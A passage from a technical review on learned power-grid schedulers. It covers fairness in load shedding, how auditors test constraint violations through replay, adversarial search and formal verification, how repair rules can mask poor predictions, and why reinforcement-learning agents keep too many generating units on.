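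The cause of the pattern is harder to establish. Carvallo and colleagues attribute many of the blackouts to disconnections and emergency cuts that ERCOT triggered, so operating decisions mattered as well as storm damage. ERCOT ordered the total amount to be cut, but local utilities chose the circuits. A rule that doesn't refer to race can still produce a racial gap if the circuits it exempts are mostly in white districts. E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* traces Austin's divided geography to a 1928 city plan, and many East Austin residents told its reporter that they did not believe the cuts were fair. Areas could also appear dark on a satellite image because local lines were broken or people had left home. To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know which circuits each utility could have cut, which it did cut, and what rule it followed.

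Outside emergencies of this kind, dispatch probably plays a smaller part. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* covers 2,447 American counties from 2018 to 2020, and most of the outages coincided with severe weather. Louisiana and Arkansas had many counties with both high social vulnerability and frequent outages of eight hours or more. Better-maintained lines may help those counties more than any change to a scheduler. None of this evidence comes from a learned scheduler, but a model trained on utilities' past decisions about which circuits to cut would reproduce any pattern in those decisions.

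### Dispatch or compensation

Fairness can reasonably be left out of dispatch if the operator minimises total cost and tariffs or payments then compensate whoever loses. In the two-area example, the cheapest plan cuts 17.4 MWh more from the South than equal percentage cuts would, and 17.4 MWh less from the North. At the stated prices, the North gains $173,684 and the South loses $171,947, so any payment from North to South between those two sums leaves both better off than equal percentage cuts would. *Computation of Price Signals for Controlling Flexible Prosumers in Distribution Grids* (2026) similarly suggests that fairness may be unnecessary for households with solar panels and flexible demand if the network operator pays them for curtailment. In its simulations, more equal costs between households meant higher total costs.

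Chen and colleagues call the choice of fairness measure a policy decision. An engineer who picks a Gini limit makes that decision for everyone on the network, which raises the question of who should have the authority to make it. Regulators already set tariffs to balance cost against social aims, as de Carvalho and colleagues describe, and they answer to the public for the result. Customers can see a payment on their bills, but a fairness term in a training reward may not be visible to anyone.

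The argument depends on the South being paid. De Carvalho and colleagues note that network operators and customers in well-placed locations usually bear the cost of fairness schemes, so both have a reason to prefer dispatch without them. If there is no compensation scheme, the South is cut and gets nothing in return. The prices may also be unfair. If the South's $9,900 is lower because its residents are poorer and said in a survey that they would pay less to avoid an outage, the scheduler cuts them first because they are poor, and compensation at the same price repeats the error. Payment after the fact does little for someone whose breathing equipment stopped during an outage.

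Chen and colleagues conclude that fairness belongs in the design from the start, since profit-maximising prices already determine who takes part. Leaving fairness out also affects who bears the cuts, because a linear objective leads to a corner solution, meaning an extreme allocation, even if nobody has considered which one.

The case for minimising cost and compensating those who lose is strong for curtailed solar output and battery wear, because these losses are mostly financial, meters can measure them, and a contract can set the payment in advance. The case is weaker when homes lose supply, especially for long periods or repeatedly. For these losses, a regulator can set a ceiling on what any area may lose and let the scheduler minimise cost within it. In the example, a ceiling of 25% limits the South's cut to 20 MW, moves 10 MW to the North and costs $1,000. Exceeding the ceiling should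 carry a high penalty rather than be banned outright, because a damaged line can make the ceiling impossible to meet. The scheduler should log every breach and the customers affected.

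## Checking the limits by sampling, adversarial search and proof

Whether a finished scheduler's plans stay within the stated limits is a matter of fact, while weighing cost, rare events and fairness takes judgement. An auditor can test the scheduler on cases from outside its training data, search for inputs that make it break a limit, or prove that no input in a stated range causes a violation above a certain size. A proof is the strongest evidence, but so far researchers have proved bounds only for limits that apply at a single moment, such as those on generator output and line flow.

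### Who enforces each limit

The auditor first needs a list of the limits and of the part of the system that enforces each one. For example, *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that finished fourth in the EPRI competition. A Transformer, a type of neural network that can relate every hour of the plan to every other, predicts which of the 51 generators are on. Fixed rules then repair the prediction, and a dispatch calculation sets the generators' outputs. A full version also uses an exact solver, but the table describes the system without it.

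| Limit | How to check it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Output plus unserved energy, minus surplus, equals demand | Dispatch calculation |
| Output | Each unit is between its minimum and maximum, or at zero when off | Dispatch calculation |
| Ramping | The change from hour to hour is within the unit's limit | Repair rules, then dispatch calculation |
| Minimum on and off times | Count the hours between switches | Repair rules |
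| Line flows | Calculate the flows and compare them with the ratings | Nothing |
| Voltages | Solve the full power-flow equations | Nothing |
| Loss of any one component | Remove each component in turn and repeat the checks | Nothing |

The neural network is not guaranteed to meet any of these limits. Training it on a solver's plans only makes violations less common. Designers can build a simple limit into a network, for instance by scaling its last layer so that every output falls between a unit's minimum and maximum, but this is harder for limits that link several hours or several units. The competition's model of the Irish system has no lines, so nothing enforces the last three limits. Za'ter and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about more complex power networks.

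The auditor should write the checking program from the list of limits, not reuse the developers' code, and should run it on the final plan because one repair rule can undo another. For example, switching a unit on to cover demand may cut short its minimum off time. The program also has to check limits that carry over from one plan to the next. If a unit with a six-hour minimum running time starts at 11 p.m., the next day's plan must keep it on until 5 a.m. The program should report unserved energy separately, because a plan can satisfy the balance equation and still leave demand unmet.

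### Replaying held-out cases

In a replay test, the scheduler plans days it was not trained on, and the auditor checks every plan. The result depends heavily on which days the test covers.

Suppose a learned rule sets the output of generator C, which is ready. A and B can supply 160 MW between them, so at demand $d$ the correct output of C is $\max(0,\,d-160)$. The rule instead gives $0.9\max(0,\,d-158)$, which starts C a little early and then raises it a little too slowly. If C produces too much, A or B can produce less, so only a shortage matters. Above 160 MW the shortage is

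$$(d-160)-0.9\,(d-158)=0.1\,(d-178),$$

which is negative until demand reaches 178 MW. Tests up to 178 MW therefore show no shortage at all. At 190 MW, C should produce 30 MW and the rule gives 28.8 MW, so customers are 1.2 MW short.

The average violation hides this. If test demand is spread evenly between 150 and 190 MW, the average shortage is 0.18 MW. If demand is 190 MW in 1% of hours and 150 MW in the rest, the average is 0.012 MW. A developer could reduce it further without changing the scheduler by adding easy hours to the test. Averaging signed errors is worse, because C's extra output at moderate demand cancels the shortage at the peak. A more useful report gives the share of plans with any violation, the largest violation of each limit, and the input that caused it.

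A clean record also proves less than it appears to. If a scheduler passes $n$ independent, representative tests, the data still allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Za'ter and colleagues' full system met every limit in 500 test cases. That result is compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, or about two failed plans a year if the operator makes one plan a day. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026) reports no failures on 30 test days for a network with 500 nodes, which is compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%.

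The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent of the training data. Za'ter and colleagues built more than 420,000 training samples by altering the demand, wind and solar profiles in the competition's 2,620 cases, then validated the model on 500 of the original cases. Many of those 500 probably had close variants in the training data. A stricter test would set whole weeks aside before generating any variants.

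### Searching for the worst input

An adversarial search looks for failures directly. Let $v(x)$ be the amount by which the plan for input $x$ exceeds a limit, with a negative value when there is room to spare. The search repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases $v$,

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big[x_k+\eta\,\nabla v(x_k)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the input back into the permitted range if it has left it.

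In the example, a search that starts at 170 MW climbs to 190 MW and finds the 1.2 MW shortage. A search that starts at 155 MW stays at that value, because the rule's output and the correct answer are both zero there and the slope is zero. One that starts at 159 MW moves down, because the rule's unnecessary output shrinks in that direction. The auditor therefore needs many starting points. If the program records every negative value of $v$ as zero, the slope is zero up to 178 MW and the search from 170 MW also fails.

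When an adversarial search finds a violation, anyone can check the input that caused it, and the worst violation must be at least as large. Failing to find one does not prove that the limits always hold. The permitted inputs also have to be realistic, or the search may return a case such as full wind at one site and none at the neighbouring site.

The same idea can measure how much room a commitment leaves for changes in demand. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, hold the commitment fixed and look for the smallest change in loads that leaves no workable dispatch. They write the output and line limits as $Ap+B\delta+c\le 0$, where $p$ is the dispatch and $\delta$ the change in loads, and solve

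$$\min_{\mu\ge 0,\ \delta}\ \delta^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^{\top}\mu=0,\quad \mu^{\top}(B\delta+c)>0.$$

Combining the limits with the weights $\mu$ cancels out the dispatch and leaves a positive number that the limits require to be zero or less, so no dispatch can satisfy them all.

Any load change the search finds that causes a failure is an upper bound on the smallest such change. To get a lower bound, Chevalier and Wheeler choose a starting dispatch and a formula for how generators respond to load changes. If this response stays within every limit for all changes up to some size, no smaller change can cause a failure. For example, with C off and demand at 150 MW, A could run at 95 MW and B at 55 MW, and each could take half of any increase. This serves every rise up to 10 MW, and any larger rise is impossible to serve, so the two bounds are equal. The lower bound is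 hard to establish on real networks. For a 14-node network, a leading commercial solver found the right answer but after an hour still could not rule out any smaller change.

An auditor could use this measure to compare a learned commitment with the exact solver's. Both commitments may meet every limit at the forecast demand while one leaves much less room for error. In the example, readying C raises the margin from 10 to 50 MW.

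### Proving a bound over a whole range

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, including those that no test or search has tried. It is possible because many neural networks consist of weighted sums followed by the function $z=\max(0,x)$, known as a ReLU. If $x$ lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$, four inequalities and one on/off variable $b$ describe the function exactly:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z\le U\,b,\qquad z\le x-L\,(1-b),\qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

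When $b=1$ the constraints force $z=x$, and when $b=0$ they force $z=0$. Writing every ReLU this way turns the trained network into a set of constraints. A mixed-integer solver, the same kind of software that solves unit commitment, can then search for the input that maximises the violation. The answer is exact if the solver finishes, and if it stops early it still gives an upper limit on the worst violation. For the learned rule, over demand from 150 to 190 MW, the solver would return a worst violation of 1.2 MW, at a demand of 190 MW.

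The number of on/off variables grows with the number of ReLUs, so this method becomes slow for large networks. Bound propagation is faster. It encloses each ReLU between simple limits and carries those limits through the network. The crudest version uses only ranges. The correct output of C lies between 0 and 30 MW and the rule's output between 0 and 28.8 MW, so the shortage cannot exceed 30 MW. This bound is true but nearly useless, because it ignores that both outputs depend on the same demand.

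Straight lines work better. Between 150 and 190 MW, $\max(0,\,d-160)$ never exceeds $0.75\,(d-150)$, and $\max(0,\,d-158)$ is never below $d-158$. Therefore

$$\text{shortage}\le 0.75\,(d-150)-0.9\,(d-158)=29.7-0.15\,d,$$

which is at most 7.2 MW, at $d=150$. Choosing a better slope for the lower line reduces the bound to 6 MW. Splitting the range at 160 MW removes the remaining looseness: below that point C is not needed, and above it both functions are exactly straight.

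| Method | Result for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Tests up to 178 MW | No shortage seen |
| Search from 170 MW | A shortage of 1.2 MW exists |
| Ranges only | Shortage is at most 30 MW |
| Straight-line bounds | Shortage is at most 7.2 MW |
| Straight-line bounds after one split | Shortage is at most 1.2 MW |
| Mixed-integer solver | Worst shortage is exactly 1.2 MW |

A bound of 7.2 MW shows that the shortage can't exceed 7.2 MW, but the worst possible shortage may be smaller. If the operator always has 10 MW available elsewhere, the bound is enough to accept the rule. If only 5 MW is available, deciding requires either lowering the bound to 5 MW or less or finding a shortage above 5 MW. Even the exact answer applies only to the stated range. At 200 MW, which is outside that range, the rule would be 2.2 MW short.

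### What worst-case proofs have found

Venzke, Qu and colleagues brought the method to power scheduling in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). They trained neural networks to predict generator outputs on test grids with 9 to 300 nodes, using the DC approximation. They let each load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum and sampled 100,000 cases. They then used a mixed-integer solver to find the largest amount by which any generator could exceed its limits anywhere in that range.

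| Nodes in the grid | Average over test cases | Worst in 100,000 samples | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.71 MW | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW |
| 57 | 0.24 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW |
| 118 | 8.21 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
| 300 | 15.33 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |

On the 118-node grid, the proven worst case was 23.5% of the maximum total load. The worst line overload there was 510.8 MW, nearly 33 times the worst in the samples. The proofs also showed that no input in the range could overload a line on the 57-node grid.

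These worst cases lay at the edge of the input range, where some loads are at their highest or lowest permitted values. On three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points from each end of every load's range reduced all the worst cases by more than 80%. A designer can therefore train the scheduler on a wider range than it will meet in use. In about half of the trained networks, the generator that exceeded its limits most was the one that makes up any difference between predicted output and demand. Small errors in all the other predictions accumulate at that generator.

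The worst input may still never occur. Loads usually rise and fall together, but a separate range for each load allows one street to be at its peak while the next is at its minimum. Venzke and colleagues' formulation accepts any range that linear inequalities can describe, so an auditor could add limits on total demand or on the difference between neighbours to make the worst case more realistic.

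An auditor who compares schedulers only by their average violation can choose the one with the larger worst-case violation. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, compared networks trained with different penalties. On the 118-node grid, the standard network exceeded generator limits by 0.66 MW on average and by 572 MW in the worst case. A network trained with an exponential penalty for violations exceeded them by 3.23 MW on average, but by 177 MW in the worst case.

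In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to the full AC equations, which include voltages. They used grids with 57 to 793 nodes and added a bound on the worst violation to the training loss, calculating it with CROWN, a fast form of bound propagation that uses straight lines. After training, they computed tighter bounds with a slower method that splits the range. That method can only decide whether a violation stays below a given value, so they tried one value after another. When it ran out of time, they kept the last bound it had proved.

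One of their designs predicts the voltage at every node and calculates all other quantities from those voltages. The table shows its largest violations of the limits on generators' active power, in units normally equal to 100 MW on these test grids.

| Nodes in the grid | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven bound | Worst-case training: worst in 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: proven bound |
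|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

Worst-case training made the bounds far smaller but did not improve the test results. Part of the reduction comes from the network being easier to verify rather than behaving better. A bound of 3,820 units would mean a violation of 382,000 MW on a grid with a load of about 13,000 MW, so the bound is loose. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose approximations and short time limits. For the 793-node network with worst-case training, the true worst violation is between 76 and 466 MW.

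Giraud and colleagues say that they verified all operational constraints for the first time. They computed a bound on violations of each type of limit, but this does not show that the networks keep every limit. The voltage-predicting design was proven to cause no line overloads only on the 57-node grid. On the 793-node grid, the proven bound for voltage violations fell from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which is still far too large for an operator to accept. Voltage errors are hard to contain in this design because calculating the currents magnifies them. On a line with very low impedance, a 1% voltage error can become a current error of 50 units.

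The bounds also did not cover whether the plan delivers the right amount of power to each load, which was on the list. On the 793-node grid, total delivered active power was within 1.3% of total demand after worst-case training, because errors at different nodes cancelled out. The match at individual loads averaged only 84.9%, down from 89.5% with ordinary training.

Giraud and colleagues' other design predicts generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation. This calculation guarantees balance, but it works by repeated approximation, so bounds cannot be carried through it to prove that line flows stay within their limits. On the 300-node grid, worst-case training of this design reduced the bounds on generator violations, but the worst line overload in tests rose from 1.20 to 1.77 units. Neither design covers ramping limits, which link a generator's output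 in one hour to its output in the next.

### Outages the model has not seen

Losing a line or generator changes the problem itself, not just its inputs. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed network, and Giraud and colleagues vary only demand, so their proofs do not apply to a grid with a line out of service.

Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 60 MW, supply all of the South's 80 MW of demand. Each line carries 40 MW, and a replay of ordinary days shows ample spare capacity. If one line fails, the other has to carry 80 MW, which is 20 MW above its rating. To withstand this, a plan needs at least 20 MW of generation running in the South beforehand. A scheduler whose inputs include demand but not the state of the lines will also produce the same plan after the failure as before it.

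An auditor therefore has to test both whether the plan can withstand a failure and whether the scheduler can respond to one. For the first test, the auditor removes each component in turn, recalculates the flows and checks the limits. For the second, the auditor gives the scheduler the damaged grid and checks the new plan. The second test must use components whose failure never appeared in training. If the training data include a broken line on Monday and the test uses the same broken line on Tuesday, the result is weak evidence of how the scheduler would respond if other lines broke.

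Single outages are few enough to check completely. The 118-node grid has 186 lines, so there are 186 single outages and 17,205 pairs. Venzke and colleagues needed 1.4 minutes on average for the final step of their proofs. At that speed, repeating the step would take a little over four hours for all the single outages and about 17 days for all the pairs, so an auditor would have to select the pairs that matter most, such as lines on the same towers.

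The EPRI competition data cannot support this kind of test, because the generators have the same characteristics in every case and no unit is ever missing. A model trained on these data may schedule a broken unit with high confidence, and the repair rules will catch the mistake only if they take the list of outages as input.

### Repair rules and solvers in the loop

Most practical designs correct the raw predictions. Za'ter and colleagues' Transformer got about 98% of on/off decisions right, but only 31.6% of its raw plans were feasible. Each plan has 3,672 decisions, so the average plan had about 73 mistakes. One plan was 98.7% correct but infeasible because it broke minimum on and off times.

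Their repair works in three steps:

1. It extends running and idle periods to their minimum lengths, then switches on the cheapest units until capacity and ramping ability cover demand.
2. It switches off the most expensive units that demand does not require and confirms that a dispatch exists.
3. It trims the first and last hours of a unit's run if the unit would produce little in them.

These rules alone made all 500 plans feasible and reduced the median extra cost relative to the solver from 0.4% to 0.25%. Starting the solver from the repaired plan and holding the most confident decisions fixed reduced it to 0.07%.

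*Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026) leaves more decisions to the solver by fixing only the most confident ones. It fixes a generator on if its predicted probability of being on is above an upper threshold and off if it is below a lower one, with separate thresholds for each generator. The tuning procedure starts by fixing almost every decision and tests the result on validation days. Whenever the fixed decisions leave no plan within 1% of the best cost, the procedure finds a small group of decisions that would have to be free to allow one, and widens the gap between the thresholds to free them.

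In tests on 525 days, the plans were much more likely to be feasible when the solver made some of the decisions. The main version uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which averages the solver's plans for similar past days. When Fritz and colleagues fixed every decision using a 50% probability cutoff, only 58 plans were feasible. With tuned thresholds, which left some decisions to the solver, 524 were. For the classifier they used in the competition, the figures were 7 and 515. All the failures with tuned thresholds came from minimum on and off times. If a unit has to run for at least four hours but the classifier fixes it off at nine o'clock, on at ten and off again at eleven, the solver cannot make the plan feasible.

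*Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) also fixes only decisions that stay the same across similar conditions, and leaves the solver to enforce all operating and network limits. Any plan the solver returns is therefore feasible, but this alone doesn't guarantee that a feasible plan exists once some decisions are fixed, as Fritz and colleagues' failures show.

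Meeting the cost tolerance on a finite sample of days does not guarantee meeting it on others. The tuned thresholds allowed a plan within 1% of the best cost on every validation day, but on the test days the main version's cost gap averaged 0.48% and reached 6.63%. These figures exclude the day on which the method found no plan.

### How repair can hide a poor proposal

A final plan can look excellent even if the model contributed almost nothing to it. In *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, the raw predictions failed on 95% of test days for a 118-node grid and on all 30 test days for the 500-node grid. A repair step that switched on the cheapest spare units made every plan feasible. The cost was within 2.9% of the solver's on the smaller grid and within 0.2% on the larger one. However, the solver had stopped anywhere up to 5% from the best answer,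 so the 0.2% figure is a poor measure of how close the repaired plans were to the best answer.

The repair method can matter more than the quality of the prediction. *Solving Unit Commitment Problems with Graph Neural Network based Initial Commitment Prediction* (2025) found that its own repair method produced cheaper plans from poor predictions than the feasibility pump, a standard technique, did from good ones. *Risk-Aware Control and Optimization for High-Renewable Power Grids* (2022), by contrast, calls it crucial that the prediction is almost feasible and almost optimal before repair begins. The two findings are compatible because how good a prediction has to be depends on how much the repair can change.

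To separate the two contributions, the auditor should record the raw proposal, count how many decisions the repair changes, and run the repair on a trivial proposal, such as every unit off. If the final plans are nearly as good, the scheduler's behaviour comes mainly from the repair rules, so the audit has to examine those rules. A rising number of repairs over time is an early warning that conditions have moved away from the training data, even while every final plan passes.

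Repair can remove a precaution as well as a mistake. Suppose a model has learned to keep generator C ready because there is a 1% chance of a 190 MW peak. A and B can cover the forecast demand of 150 MW, so a rule like the second step of Za'ter and colleagues' repair would switch C off as unnecessary capacity. The repaired plan would be cheaper and feasible at the forecast demand, but the peak would leave customers 30 MW short. The price on unserved energy in the training reward would not prevent this, because the repair rule doesn't include that price.

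### Why a feasible plan may still serve the wrong aim

The limits rule out some plans but do not rank the rest. With demand at 190 MW and C off, cutting the full 30 MW from the South and sharing the cut equally both satisfy the limits. A scheduler can also satisfy every limit and still spend too much, for example by keeping too many units on, as Pramita and O'Sullivan's reinforcement-learning agents did.

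A high feasibility rate does not rule out power cuts. Fritz and colleagues treat unserved energy as an expensive source of supply, so a plan that leaves demand unmet still counts as feasible. When they fixed every generator's decisions that had a probability above 90% or below 10%, all 525 plans passed. Yet the worst had an optimality gap of 96.04%, which by their formula means that it cost about 25 times the lower bound on the best possible cost. Fuel alone could hardly explain that cost, so the plan probably left customers without power and incurred the penalty for unserved energy. The published results contain no other sign of a power cut.

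## Comparing the scheduler with an exact optimum, a simple rule and its own reward

When a scheduler stays within every limit but its schedules cost far more than a benchmark's, there are three possible explanations. The training reward may differ from the written objective, training may have failed to optimise a correct reward, or the benchmark may solve a different problem, in which case the scheduler may be fine. The cost gap can be the same in all three cases, so the auditor needs further comparisons to tell them apart.

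### What each comparison separates

Let $W(\pi)$ be the average cost of scheduler $\pi$ under the written objective, including penalties, and let $R(\pi)$ be the negative of its average training reward, so that lower is better for both. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the exact optimum for the same problem. Let $\mu$ be a simple rule, such as the merit-order rule, which switches on generators from cheapest to most expensive until capacity covers demand plus a margin.

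| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $W(\pi)\approx W(\pi^{*})$, but the published benchmark is much cheaper | The benchmark solves a different problem |
| $W(\pi)>W(\mu)$ and $R(\pi)<R(\mu)$ | The training reward differs from the written objective |
| $W(\pi)>W(\mu)$ and $R(\pi)>R(\mu)$ | Training failed to optimise the reward |

The own-reward test compares the scheduler's reward, $R(\pi)$, with the simple rule's, $R(\mu)$. If the rule scores higher, a better policy than the scheduler's exists for that reward. A scheduler that outscores the rule may still be some way short of the best policy.

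The three-generator example shows how the test can expose a bad reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Mixed-Integer Programming for Power Plant Scheduling* (O'Malley, de Mars and colleagues, 2022) applied a logarithm to the reward during training, because the extreme cost of shortages can make agents too cautious. Suppose the three-generator scheduler minimises the average natural logarithm of the hour's cost, with unserved energy at $10,000/MWh. With C off, the hour costs $4,500 at ordinary demand and $305,000 in the peak, and the average logarithm is 8.45. With C ready, the costs are $6,500 and $10,000, and the average logarithm is 8.78. The scheduler therefore leaves C off, which costs $970 an hour more on average under the written objective. A rule that always readies C would score better than the scheduler on $W$ but worse on $R$. More training wouldn't help, because the scheduler has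 already found the best policy for its reward.

### Solving the scheduler's own problem exactly

Pramita and O'Sullivan gave their agents the Irish benchmark without its hydro plants, batteries and pumped storage. The solutions supplied with the benchmark use all of these, and hydro and storage provide about 7% of the energy. Pramita and O'Sullivan therefore solved the reduced problem themselves for 100 test cases that the agents had not seen. The solver proved 77 of the plans optimal to within 0.1%, and the other 23 were within 0.46% of its bound.

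This optimum had a median fuel and start-up cost 1.090 times that of the solutions supplied with the published benchmark, so a perfect agent would have looked 9% too expensive. Copying the benchmark's on/off decisions would have looked much better, at 1.020 times the cost, but the generators it switched on met only 93.4% of demand without hydro and storage.

Exact solvers also stop before they reach the optimum. Za'ter and colleagues report that about 20% of their final plans were cheaper than the solver's. Both calculations stopped once they were within 0.25% of the best possible cost, so a plan can be slightly cheaper than the solver's without being optimal. Fritz and colleagues avoid this confusion by measuring every plan against the solver's lower bound. The full solver's plans had an average gap of 0.19%, which accounts for a substantial part of the 0.48% gap they report for their learned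 method.

A simple rule can reveal an error in the benchmark. Tang wrote a greedy algorithm for the EPRI competition, expecting it to beat the learned methods. It came within about 10% of the optimum, but some of the learned methods did better. However, UnitCommitment.jl, the software that had generated the competition's solutions, rejected one of the algorithm's valid plans as infeasible. Tang traced the fault to a typing error in a 2020 paper, which had inverted the signs in a constraint for generators that may run for a single hour. The software's developers have since corrected it. A constraint that wrongly rejects plans can make the supposed optimum too expensive, and a model that imitates such solutions learns to avoid valid plans.

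The optimum should also be calculated from the same information the scheduler has. Some earlier studies found that reinforcement learning combined with tree search beat a deterministic mixed-integer program, which plans for one forecast and holds a fixed reserve. O'Malley and colleagues added a stochastic program that accounts for 13 possible levels of demand. Over 40 test days, it was the cheapest method at every system size from 10 to 50 generators. With 50 generators, its schedules cost $78.6 million, compared with $81.9 million for the deterministic program and $100.7 million for the better of two learned agents. An agent that beats the deterministic program may therefore still do worse than a solver that plans for the same uncertainty.

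### How well a simple rule does

Pramita and O'Sullivan's merit-order rule ranks generators by average cost at full output. Each hour, it keeps running the units that must stay on and adds the cheapest available ones until capacity reaches a chosen multiple of net demand. They also tested a fixed fleet, which keeps the same cheap units on for all 72 hours. Comparing a scheduler with this fleet shows how much the scheduler gains by adapting.

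The table compares these with the optimum and with three learned policies. The cost column covers fuel and start-ups, and the penalised column adds the benchmark's penalties for unserved and surplus energy. All the plans went through the same dispatch calculation.

| Policy | Cost above optimum | Penalised cost above optimum | Demand served | Average units on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0% | 0% | 100.00% | 12.9 |
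| Merit-order rule, no margin | 1.6% | 24.3% | 99.84% | 12.7 |
| Merit-order rule, 20% margin | 7.1% | 10.1% | 99.98% | 15.1 |
| Fixed fleet of 26 units | 63.2% | 198% | 99.95% | 26.0 |
| Agent trained from scratch on the written objective | 43.5% | 48% | 99.99% | 27.6 |
| Imitation of the solver | −0.9% | 253% | 98.60% | 12.9 |
| Imitation, then cautious fine-tuning | 2.6% | 5.2% | 99.98% | 14.8 |

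The agents trained from scratch used two standard methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probability of each decision in small steps, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much each decision is worth. Whatever the reward and settings, these agents kept about twice the optimal number of units on, and their fuel and start-up costs were 39% to 64% above the optimum. The PPO agents cost between 6% less and 14% more than a fixed fleet that served the same share of demand. They switched units in step with demand, but around a level about twice the optimum, so an auditor who checked only whether commitment followed demand would have missed the problem.

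The policy that imitated the solver looks 0.9% cheaper than the optimum because it left 2,453 MWh unserved per case. At $12,533/MWh, the penalty for that shortfall is about $31 million, which brings the penalised cost to three and a half times the optimum. The number of units on doesn't reveal the failure either, since it matches the optimum at 12.9. The imitation-only policies reproduced 98.9% to 99.6% of their teachers' decisions, but a few wrong decisions led them into situations absent from the teachers' plans, where they made more mistakes.

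Pricing unserved energy also reverses the ranking of the merit-order rules. The version without a margin has the lowest fuel and start-up costs, but it leaves 215 MWh unserved per case. When the cost of that energy is included, the version with a 20% margin is the best of them.

Reusing old plans is another simple baseline. Fritz and colleagues took the schedules of the 50 most similar past cases, calculated what each would cost in the new case, and kept the cheapest feasible one. On the full system this always produced a feasible plan, and the gap averaged 5.4% but reached 90% in the worst case.

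### Why the agents kept spare units on

The own-reward test showed that the agents had learned to do well on the problem they faced in training, which included their own random mistakes. When they chose the more likely option for every unit, as they would in use, the merit-order rule outperformed every one of them on the shaped reward by a factor of 1.6 to 5, which at first suggested that training had failed. But when the randomness of training was restored and similar randomness was added to the rule, all 12 PPO agents in the test had costs 16% to 63% lower than those of the best version of the rule.

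Pramita and O'Sullivan explain the spare units as insurance against these mistakes:

1. The agent gives each of the 51 units its own probability of being on, and during training it draws each decision independently. This exploration lets it find out what other choices would earn.
2. Some of the draws switch off a unit that the system needs, and the unit then has to stay off for its minimum time. Unserved energy costs $12,533/MWh, while a spare unit typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour.
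3. Plans with spare units therefore earn more reward on average, so training raises the probability of keeping those units on.
4. In use, the scheduler takes the more likely option for each unit. The random mistakes stop, but the spare units stay on.

The same thing would happen with three generators. Suppose demand is certain to be 150 MW, so C is never needed, but training switches B off at random in 5% of hours. Without C, 50 MWh of demand goes unserved in each of those hours, and shortages cost an average of $25,000 an hour across all hours. Readying C costs $2,000 an hour and lets it replace 40 of the 50 MW, which lowers the average total cost to $7,200 an hour, including shortages, C's fuel and readying. C is worth readying whenever training switches B off in more than about 0.5% of hours. Once the scheduler is in use and B stays on, readying C wastes $2,000 an hour.

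The extra terms in the shaped reward were not necessary for the over-commitment, because agents trained on the written objective alone still kept 27.6 to 29.3 units on. These agents served demand more reliably than those trained on the shaped reward, keeping unserved energy below 1 MWh in about 90% of cases instead of 71%. Their training also used a different dispatch calculation, so the reward was not the only change.

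Two results count against another possible explanation, that training hardly changed the agents' policies. An untrained policy gives each unit a probability of about one half of being on, which puts an average of 25.5 units on, close to the final numbers. But the number of units on fell early in training and then levelled off. Also, when Pramita and O'Sullivan started agents from a policy that kept only 13.8 units on, the number rose to between 22.6 and 24.9 with the standard settings.

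They then simulated how many units the merit-order rule should keep on if each decision that the limits left open could flip at random. Under the written objective, the best number of units rose from 14.7 with no flips to 27.8 when 20% of decisions flipped. Most of the trained PPO agents lay close to the simulated curve. This match is weak support, because very different numbers of units cost almost the same when flips are frequent. With 10% of decisions flipped, keeping on anywhere from 19 to 28 units came within about 7% of the lowest cost.

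In the most direct test, an agent that had begun with few spare units was fine-tuned in a simulator that flipped each open decision with a fixed probability. The table gives the results at the end of training, with the randomness removed.

| Decisions flipped in training | Units on afterwards | Units predicted | Penalised cost above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 14.7 | 4.5% |
| 2% | 17.2 | 16.9 | 13.2% |
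| 5% | 17.0 | 18.0 | 17.3% |
| 10% | 17.8 | 22.4 | 33.2% |
| 20% | 19.1 | 27.8 | 62% |

Only the noise differed between these runs, so they are good evidence that exploration makes the agent keep more units on. The noise also reduced the share of demand served. With 20% of decisions flipped, the agent had four more units on than without noise but served 99.68% of demand instead of 99.99%.

### Results that fit less well

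At the higher noise levels, the agents added far fewer units than predicted. With 20% of decisions flipped, the number of units was still rising steeply when training ended, so the small training steps may have limited it. With 10% flipped, the number had nearly levelled off at 17.8, well below the predicted 22.4.

One variant of PPO had no entropy bonus, the extra reward that keeps an agent's choices unpredictable. By the end of training, it randomly departed from its preferred decisions only 7% of the time. At that rate, the simulation predicts 18 to 19 units on, but the variant kept 26 to 27 on. It may have settled on that number earlier in training, when its choices were more random, but the study doesn't test this.

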